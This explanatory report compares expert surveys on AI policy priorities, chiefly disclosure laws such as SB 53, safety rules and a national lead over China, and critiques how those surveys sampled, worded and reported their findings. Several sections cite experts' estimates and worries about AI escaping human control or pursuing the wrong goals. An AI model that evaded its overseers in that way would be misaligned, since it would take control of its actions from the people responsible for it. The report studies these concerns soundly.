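# Expert views on whether transparency, safety regulation or a competitive edge should come first in AI policy

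## The three priorities and how expert opinion on them is measured

AI policy consists of the laws, agreements and official decisions through which governments try to steer how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. A government can make those companies disclose more about their work, require them to follow safety rules, or help them stay ahead of foreign rivals. Most governments do some of each. Experts disagree about which aim should come first when two conflict, and surveys of those experts use such different questions that their results are easy to misread.

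### What the three terms cover

Transparency here means duties or commitments on AI developers to disclose how they build, test and govern their models, and what goes wrong. (Researchers sometimes also use the word for the study of a model's inner workings, a separate subject.) California enacted such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has revenues above $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to a state office within 15 days. The developer largely decides what the plan contains. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular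 standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

Safety regulation means binding rules on what developers must do before or after release, such as testing, risk limits or licences. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a US Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, a company that publishes an alarming test result can still release the model, whereas under the Senate draft the government could stop it. The two categories overlap somewhat, because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the plans they write and publish.

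Competitive edge means a country's lead over rivals in AI capability, chips or adoption. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, announced a measure to protect that lead. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent them in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if they are for data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

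People who agree that a competitive edge matters may still disagree about what it is. At a conference covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measured American success by market share, which favors selling abroad, including to China. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought the advantage in chips might be the only one the United States had left and wanted to keep those chips out of China. Both would say yes to a survey question about "keeping the lead". Jessica Brandt goes further in McGuire, Duffy and colleagues' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, where she counts several overlapping contests and suspects that "race" is the wrong metaphor.

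### The case for each

One argument for transparency is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for this reason. Disclosure also builds up the evidence legislators would need to write stricter rules later.

Advocates of safety regulation answer that a company can disclose a danger and go ahead anyway, and that competition gives it a reason to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of common ground among AI researchers from around the world, cites recent incidents that market incentives alone did not prevent, even though researchers had predicted them and known how to mitigate them for years.

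At a conference covered by Axios, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the United States must put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety because the winner's values will dominate AI. Domestic rules slow only the companies that have to obey them, so a country that restrains its own companies may end up living with systems built by a less careful rival.

The first two camps often want the same things but disagree about timing. A second California Assembly analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on the dilemma that measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or unable to act in time.

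### Where they collide and where they help one another

Suppose a law requires three months of outside testing before release. Chris McGuire, in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, put the American lead over Chinese companies at seven months. The testing would probably cut that lead by less than three months, because a company can train its next model while outsiders test the current one. But the company would still lose three months of sales and use, and adoption is also part of a competitive edge.

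Disclosure can help a developer's rivals. The text of SB 53 in AGORA lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed, where they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Redaction protects the company, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether a missing paragraph held a valuable method or an embarrassing test result.

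Transparency and safety regulation can also conflict because federal law can override state law. The Senate draft that Stan described would override state AI laws, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are all built around disclosure. A federal safety law could therefore remove some existing transparency requirements, depending on which ones the final text preserves.

In other respects the goals support one another. A regulator cannot enforce a testing rule without knowing what the company tested and what it found, so safety regulation nearly always needs some disclosure. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can prosecute such statements even though the law sets no safety standard of its own.

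The other link is trust. Vinh Nguyen, also in McGuire and colleagues, argues that organisations are slow to adopt AI, just when speed matters, because they cannot see what it is doing inside their systems. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for governing AI, made a similar argument at the conference Axios covered, saying that America's effort to beat China would falter if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. She has a commercial interest in that being true. The *Singapore Consensus* offers somewhat firmer support, citing business polling and research in which safety and risk are a leading bottleneck to adoption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats high safety standards as a way to strengthen national competitiveness. But the trust argument covers only adoption, which is one part of a competitive edge. A rule that makes hospitals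 and banks readier to use AI may increase a country's lead in adoption but reduce its lead in capability.

### Who counts as an expert

No single profession knows enough to rank the three priorities. AI researchers know how the systems work and where they fail, but few have dealt with a hostile government. Security officials have, sometimes using classified evidence, but most have never trained a model. Economists can estimate what a rule costs and who pays, and governance scholars know which rules regulators manage to enforce.

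These experts also have different interests at stake. A company researcher's salary depends on the company's AI products, an official has an agency's mission to defend, and a governance scholar works in a field that grows when regulation does. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares researchers' views by type of employer. Researchers in companies more often agreed that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But the two groups differed little on the text and images that companies use to train models, with 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanting to require the creator's explicit permission.

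Survey results depend heavily on who counts as an expert. O'Donovan and colleagues counted anyone who had posted a paper in one of four AI-related fields of computer science between January 2020 and February 2024, including physicists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Its 272 participants qualified through at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantial publications. Among those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. People who have chosen to spend years on AI's risks probably take those risks more seriously than the average programmer does, but they have also thought about them for longer, and a survey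 can't determine which should count for more.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest way to measure expert opinion is to ask about one policy on its own, such as whether developers should have to test a frontier model before release. Respondents can say yes without giving anything up, so large majorities are common. The answers are still useful for finding opposition, because a policy that gets little support on its own will also get little support in any other kind of question.

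A trade-off question makes the respondent give up some of one goal to get more of another. An example is "Would you still require the safety test if it delayed the model by three months and a Chinese company got there first?" The answer depends on the size of the sacrifice, so a three-week delay might get a very different answer from a three-month one. If the form offers a middle option such as "balanced", the respondent can avoid the trade-off.

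In a ranking question, respondents put goals in order, but their answers don't show how much of one goal they would give up for another. The results also depend on how the list is drawn up. If it splits safety regulation into testing, licensing and liability, supporters of regulation may divide their top rankings among three entries while supporters of a competitive edge concentrate theirs on one. People also tend to favour items near the top of a list, which skews the results unless the survey software shuffles the order.

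A forecast of what will happen doesn't show what the forecaster thinks should happen. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report foreign policy experts' predictions about the state of AI in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with it. Someone who wants strict rules but has little hope of getting them would give the same answer as someone who is relieved that none are coming.

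An invented panel of 100 experts shows how far apart these questions can land. Ask the panel whether it favours safety rules, and 90 say yes. Ask the same people which of the three goals should come first, and the answers split like this:

| Goal put first | Favour safety rules | Oppose safety rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Transparency | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Competitive edge | 35 | 10 | 45 |
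| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Experts can support safety regulation without ranking it first. Suppose that 90 out of 100 experts want safety rules, but only 30 put them first, while 45 put the competitive edge first and 25 put transparency first. A newspaper could correctly report either that 90% of experts back safety rules or that the competitive edge is their top priority. If the 25 who put transparency first all have safety regulation as their second choice, safety regulation would beat the competitive edge by 55 to 45 in a straight choice between the two, even though the edge had the most first places.

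*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that 32% of US security practitioners leaned towards safety over speed, while 93% of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions favoured some regulatory standard. Those 42 chose to answer that part, so the figures do not prove that the same people favoured regulation without leaning towards safety over speed. To show that, a pollster would have to ask everyone every kind of question. A survey of 2,036 Americans came close, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents rated 20 principles, then considered the same principles with trade-offs attached, and finally chose between competing positions.

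### Who answers and who pays

No complete list of AI experts exists from which to draw a random sample that would represent them all, so researchers usually use a convenience sample, made up of people they can reach through networks or lists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues started from professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. This method, called snowball sampling, tends to bring in people who know one another. They sent 350 invitations, offered $150 for a completed survey and received 111. They warn that the group may overrepresent people who already regard AI as an important policy issue. The percentages describe those 111 people, all based in the United States, not the security profession as a whole.

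O'Donovan and colleagues came closer to a random sample. They collected the names of 165,226 authors and emailed 99,516 of them, picked at random, but the recipients chose whether to reply. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The published response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started, while the analysed responses amount to 4.3% of the invitations.

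A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, as they may well on a subject like this. If the 30% of the invented panel who put safety regulation first were twice as likely as the others to answer an email about AI policy, the survey would show their share as 46%. The figure would be about the same with a hundred replies or ten thousand, because a larger sample reduces random error but not this bias.

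The date of the answers matters too, and it can be well before the publication date. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 what researchers had told them in June and July 2024. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected their answers between April and July 2026, after two more years of AI progress.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the security survey financially. The researchers take sole responsibility for their analysis, and they publish their methods and limitations at length. If a sponsor has any influence, it usually affects the choice of topics and who responds, rather than the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues object on similar grounds to a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers run by an organisation focused on existential risk. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly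 bad, and they argue that this framing hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. Their own survey asked for the "one thing" that most worries each respondent. That wording is also slanted, because a researcher who gives extinction a one in twenty chance could reasonably answer "misinformation".

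## What AI researchers say in surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) think their survey of AI researchers is the largest so far. They received 4,260 responses in mid-2024. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation first reported on these responses in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a year before O'Donovan and colleagues' paper came out. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Among those who named the country they worked in, 25% named the United States, 11% the United Kingdom and 8% China.

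### How fast researchers want AI to develop

O'Donovan and colleagues asked how far respondents agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). But it doesn't take much caution to disagree, because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position. A researcher who is happy with the current pace would disagree, and so might one who wants development to go a little faster.

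In 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues criticise, asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 35% chose slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower. Another 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose faster progress, including 16% who wanted it much faster.

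The London researchers leaned against speed and the AI Impacts respondents leaned slightly towards it, but the difference is probably mostly due to wording. The nearest match to "as quickly as possible" on the AI Impacts scale is "much faster", which only one in six respondents chose. Neither survey suggests much appetite for drastic change, and only about a fifth of the AI Impacts respondents picked either end of the scale.

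Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The 35% therefore measures support for a slowdown that everyone joins. Support for a slowdown by one country alone is probably lower, because the usual objection to slowing down is that rivals would carry on.

Researchers don't divide neatly into those who favour caution and those who favour speed. In the London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, though only 5% did, compared with 1% of those who did not expect AGI.

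### Benefits, risks and worries

In the London survey, 54% of researchers said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal and 9% said the risks are greater, according to Tech Brew. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the British public thought the risks were greater.

Researchers can view AI favourably overall and still want strict rules. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which about 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, roughly twice the share among the public. Someone with that view has reason to support safety regulation, but also to fear that it will delay something valuable.

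Researchers gave 3,718 answers when asked for the "one thing" that worries them most, and the London team read and labelled the answers by hand. The table lists the four most common worries, then those most relevant to the three priorities. An answer could have up to three labels, so the shares overlap.

| Main worry | Share of answers | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
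| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Regulation | 4.0% | Too little, too much or badly designed |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Speed | 1.6% | Rapid development of ever larger models |
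| Slowing progress | 1.0% | AI progress stalling or pausing |
| Transparency | 0.6% | Too little clarity about how developers build and use models |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% | International competition or conflict over AI |

The 3% figure for existential risk has attracted the most attention, and it depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, explains that she did most of the labelling and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Adding "alignment and control" and a smaller label for human disempowerment brings the total to at most 8.4%, close to the share for misinformation. But combining the labels for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use gives nearly 25% of answers, so misuse was a more common worry than loss of control either way.

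The 4% who worried about regulation can't be counted for or against it, because the label covers both people who fear too much regulation and people who fear too little. About 22 people named transparency as their main worry. Support for it may be wider than that, since a researcher who worries about criminals using AI might well think disclosure is the best remedy. Others may have named a problem without having any particular policy in mind.

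Fewer than ten people gave an answer about geopolitics, and the label for those answers describes a fear of international rivalry itself. None of the published labels covers a country losing its lead. So hardly anyone volunteered the loss of a competitive edge as their greatest concern, but they were naming dangers of AI and may not have thought of falling behind as one.

### The dispute over asking about extinction

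The London team's 3% looks very different from the AI Impacts results, in which 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The two teams disagree about which kind of question is worth asking.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability hides uncertainty and leaves no room for respondents who think about risk in other terms. They also object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed.

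Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part for a related reason. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

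Grace and colleagues argue that it is worth asking AI researchers for forecasts because governments and companies have to make decisions that depend on where AI is going, and researchers know the technology and its history well enough to make educated guesses. They accept that researchers are not trained forecasters and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. They cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

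They also tested how much the wording mattered by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. It made a large difference to some forecasts. Respondents asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while those asked about occupations put the date at 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap supports the London team's doubts about such forecasts.

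The answers about extinction were steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% across three versions of the question. Dietterich's objection can also be roughly checked. When Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the three extinction questions, which asked about future AI more generally, the share was between 41% and 51%, so the assumption doesn't seem to have pushed the numbers up.

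It is harder to know how the absence of people like Dietterich affected the results. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but this doesn't show whether sceptics within each group were more likely to decline. The London survey has the same weakness and a lower response rate.

The two surveys agree more on the ranking of worries than the dispute suggests. Grace and colleagues also showed respondents 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved. False information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and scenarios in which powerful AI pursues the wrong goals ranked lower. Both groups of researchers were more concerned about people using AI badly than about AI escaping control. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey still thought loss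 of control too likely to dismiss, which matters to regulators because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a rule.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses a survey of 111 AI professionals to explain why experts disagree about catastrophe. Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those who worried least were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of safety research. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Field also asked when people should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, so their answers are weak evidence about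 the field as a whole.

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly collects forecasts from experts, which should make changes of opinion easier to follow. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported the probabilities of several scenarios without explaining that respondents were judging which scenario would best match reality. The institute agreed to correct this after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed it out.

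### What researchers say about regulation

The clearest evidence on regulation comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. Pew asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough. Of the experts, 56% said "not far enough", 28% said "too far", and 16% were unsure. The American public was only slightly more concerned about too little regulation, at 58% to 21%.

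These experts are a broader group than AI researchers. Pew Research Center staff collected the names of authors and speakers at 21 conferences, some of them about business, government or ethics, and emailed 7,933 people, offering most of them a $25 gift card. About 13% answered between August and October 2024, before the change of US administration.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe the result as a shared desire for more regulation. That is probably right for most of the 56%, but answers to the question depend on both what experts want and what they expect. An expert who wants only modest rules would choose "not far enough" if they expected none, while one who wants strict rules would have no reason to if they expected to get them. The wording also refers to the use of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking about employers who screen job applicants with AI rather than whether a company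 should test a frontier model before releasing it.

McClain and colleagues found that 53% of the AI experts they surveyed had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Low confidence in companies was more common among university experts (60%) than among those in private business (39%). This matters for the choice between transparency and safety regulation because a disclosure law leaves more decisions to companies. But an expert who trusts neither companies nor the government might reasonably prefer disclosure to a detailed rule that they expect the government to write badly.

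AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, came closer to making its respondents choose. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) says that AAAI convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers and surveyed 475 others. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of the respondents were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and that about a fifth were students. O'Donovan and colleagues quote the survey's finding that 77% put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing AGI, while 23% had the opposite preference.

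Those respondents at least had to put one aim ahead of another. But few people would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, so the question favored the option that called for an acceptable one. Respondents may also have found it easy to put AGI second, since 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. A researcher who believes that gives up less by making this choice than one who expects AGI within a few years.

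AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much society should prioritise research aimed at reducing the risks of AI, compared with how much it already did. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. A 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers also found that 68% favoured giving safety research more priority. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts of when machines could outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but support for safety research hardly changed. This is some reason to think researchers' priorities change more slowly than their forecasts.

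Safety research differs from safety regulation, however, because a government can pay for research without restricting any company. Even someone who firmly believes in a national lead could support it. People can also call a problem important without wanting to put it first, as the AI Impacts survey shows. Grace and colleagues presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

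In the 2019 survey, a majority of the 524 researchers wanted machine learning institutions to review work for potential harms before publication, a restriction that would burden the researchers themselves. They placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. Someone with those views might dislike both a military-led race and a victory for Chinese companies.

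The London researchers held a similar mixture of views. Two-thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, and a majority thought that the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. They were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for healthcare and education. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, although O'Donovan and colleagues did not define the term. If it means that anyone can download a model, foreign rivals can too, so this preference is hard to reconcile with protecting a national lead in capability.

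### Safety against a national lead

None of these results comes from a question that made researchers weigh safety against a national lead. Pew's questionnaire for experts has no question about such a lead. The London statement about speed mentions no rival, AAAI had respondents choose between two research aims, and AI Impacts told respondents to assume that everyone would speed up or slow down together. These figures therefore don't show whether AI researchers would put safety first if that meant their country lost its lead.

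In a Pew interview, an expert at a nonprofit told McClain and colleagues that "if we regulate too much, we're going to be left behind", and then said it was "wild" to have no guardrails around AI. The expert clearly had a trade-off in mind, but the survey's fixed-answer questions could not show how much of one goal they would give up for the other.

The existing answers allow a guess about how American experts would answer a trade-off question. The 28% who feared too much regulation would probably fear it at least as much if told that regulation would help China. Any change would come mainly from the 56% who feared too little, because they would now be hearing about a drawback. Support for safety regulation would probably fall below 56%, though perhaps not by much, since some respondents, like the nonprofit expert, had already thought about competition when they answered.

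For an international sample, the question would also have to specify which country's lead it refers to. Two-thirds of the London respondents who named a country worked outside the United States and China. A researcher in Germany or India may want their own country to catch up, or may prefer that one of the two leaders stay ahead of the other. An American question about "keeping the lead" would not distinguish between these views.

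## What security officials, foreign policy experts and economists say in surveys

Security officials deal with foreign rivals for a living, so they are better placed than most AI researchers to weigh safety against a national lead. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked in the Defense Department. Almost all had some experience with AI policy, risk or strategy.

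### Speed against safety

One question used a scale from strongly prioritising the speed of AI development to strongly prioritising safety. The headcounts below assume that all 111 people answered it.

| Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% | 13 |
| Lean towards safety | 20% | 22 |
| Balanced | 38% | 42 |
| Lean towards speed | 27% | 30 |
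| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% | 2 |

In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the experts' preferred balance is "already tilted toward caution". About 35 people favoured safety and 32 favoured speed, a difference of three or four people. If 67 people had chosen by coin toss, the gap would have been at least three about 80% of the time.

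Recruitment and answer order are bigger problems than chance. The panel is a convenience sample, and everyone saw the answers in the same order, which can favour the first one listed. Either problem could easily have changed the count by three people.

Shanahan and Reiner have stronger evidence on strength of feeling. Thirteen people strongly prioritised safety and only two strongly prioritised speed, a split so uneven that coin tosses would produce it less than 1% of the time. On a scale from −2 for strong speed to +2 for strong safety, the average answer was about 0.13, a slight tilt towards safety. The clearer result is that hardly anyone on the panel wanted speed above all. Official policy favours speed more than the panel did. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, according to which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect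 alignment".

It is hard to know what the 42 people in the middle want. "Balanced" might mean keeping current policy, or adding safety tests that cause little delay. The answers don't show how much speed a respondent would give up, or whether a rival would gain from the delay. In written comments, though, some respondents wanted to move resources into arms control even if the United States lost some raw capability, while one complained that leaders' attention to risk was holding back innovation.

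The panel also ranked its concerns about military AI. Losing American technological superiority to an adversary's AI came third, behind AI that speeds up operations until commanders can't keep control and weapons that kill without human authorisation. Respondents cared about the competitive edge, but as a group they worried slightly more about their own side losing control of its military AI.

Respondents seemed more cautious when asked which kind of AI development to prioritise than when asked about speed. The options differed in how independently a system acts and how wide a range of tasks it handles. Only 10% picked highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, which is roughly what the frontier companies are competing to build. Highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose got 28%, as did general-purpose systems with low autonomy. However, someone could prefer narrower systems and still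 want the country to build them as fast as possible.

### How the 61% figure arises

The survey's best-known result is about the risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe that a respondent would accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. Shanahan and Reiner take the idea from Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

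Respondents first estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They chose from a set of ranges, and 26% picked a probability of 10% or more.

They were then asked how much catastrophic risk society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. The limit was below 1% for 35% of them, while 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to set a limit. The gap between these limits is large, since a 1% chance of 10 million deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths and a 20% chance amounts to two million.

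Finally, the researchers compared each person's estimate of the risk with the most risk they thought society should accept. An estimate of 1% to 5%, for example, exceeded a limit of less than 1%. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions.

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
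| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No comparison possible | 55 | – | 50% |

The headline figure of 61% is 34 out of 56 people, combining the 25 who put the risk above their limit with the nine who put it in the same range. As a share of the whole panel, the figure could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the missing 55 would have put the risk at or above their limit, to 80%, if all of them would have. The data therefore don't establish that "a majority of national security experts" hold this view, although that may turn out to be true.

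The 24% who declined to set a limit account for about 27 of the missing people. The rest presumably gave no definite estimate of the risk or skipped a question. Those who declined to name an acceptable chance of 10 million deaths aren't necessarily unconcerned, since they may think no chance is acceptable or that such numbers mean very little. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid whatever the odds may be more urgent, and the panel found that easier. When asked about red lines, 96% said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 52% supported even the least popular ban, on AI in mass surveillance.

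The nine people whose estimate and limit fall in the same range are hard to classify. If the range is 1% to 5%, a person who estimates the risk at 2% and would accept 4% is within their limit. On that reading, only the 25 people whose estimate falls in a higher range than their limit, or 45% of the 56, clearly think the risk is too great. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nevertheless write that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold. But in a chart caption they describe the limit as the probability at which pursuing AI leadership would become unacceptable. If respondents understood the question that way, the nine should be counted with the 25.

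Later accounts reported the survey's results less precisely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release named after one respondent's remark, gives the 61% without mentioning the 56 people behind it. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI will escape human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or more, but the press release reports that 33% of respondents expect this to happen. The threshold question covered any kind of catastrophe that AI might cause, including a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili describing the result at the launch as one about losing control of AI.

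That difference affects what the result implies for policy. An official might put the risk of catastrophe at 6%, accept only 2%, and attribute five of the six percentage points to terrorists and foreign governments using AI. Slowing American companies might remove part of the remaining point, but it could add to the other five if a less careful rival took the lead. This official would count towards the 61% and could still sensibly choose speed. Many on the panel may reason this way, since 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to national security. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how people above their limit answered the question about speed and safety, so readers can't check this against the published results.

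Fieldwork ended just before the serious AI security incidents of summer 2026 became public. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the incidents would have influenced the results.

### Why a divided panel can agree on regulation

Of the 42 people who answered the optional cybersecurity questions, 39 (93%) favoured some regulatory standard as the most effective way to regulate AI's cyber risks. About 15 picked a mixture of federal minimum rules and sector-specific rules, 13 picked standards for each sector, and 11 picked mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

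The press release describes this as support for "mandatory regulations", but only the 11 people in the last group (26%) chose the option that was expressly mandatory. The question was also worded as if respondents were looking for a regulatory approach. Someone who would prefer no new rules can still have a view on which rules would work best, and respondents could apparently object to regulation in general only by saying that no approach would be effective.

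Even taken at face value, the 93% is compatible with a split over speed and safety. Only about 35 people on the whole panel leaned towards safety, so at least three or four of the 39 did not. The real number is probably much larger. If the cybersecurity group resembled the rest of the panel, it would be around 27. Someone can want both fast AI development and a security standard for power stations, because the standard need not slow work on frontier AI.

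The same 42 people came closer to naming a priority when they considered timing, with 85% wanting oversight in place before AI systems reach advanced cyber capabilities. But 92% thought AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, so oversight would come late for at least that capability.

The full panel also rated ways of preventing an AI catastrophe. Testing and evaluating models came first, with 74% giving it one of the top two scores for effectiveness. International coordination came last, at 44%. Someone who trusts testing but doubts that other countries will cooperate has reason to support domestic safety rules and still fear losing a competitive edge by slowing down. Despite the lower rating for coordination, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed.

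Respondents had little chance to choose transparency. "Monitoring and reporting" scored well as a way of preventing catastrophe, but the published findings include no question about what AI companies should have to disclose. The written comments suggest a good deal of demand for transparency. Respondents complained that the government depends on vendors it can't check, and one wrote that the government had "no independent capacity for evaluation". Disclosure would help with that, though officials without technical staff would struggle to judge what companies disclosed.

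### Foreign policy experts' forecasts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. It emailed its members and a global network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. Among those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. When rating their own knowledge, 73% said they were familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, compared with 39% for technical developments in AI.

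In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report these experts' predictions for 2035. More than 80% expected little coherence in international AI governance. On a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules, the median answer was 29. The experts disagreed much more about who will be able to build frontier AI. About 46% leaned towards two or three countries or companies, 54% leaned towards dozens, and only one in ten gave an answer near the middle.

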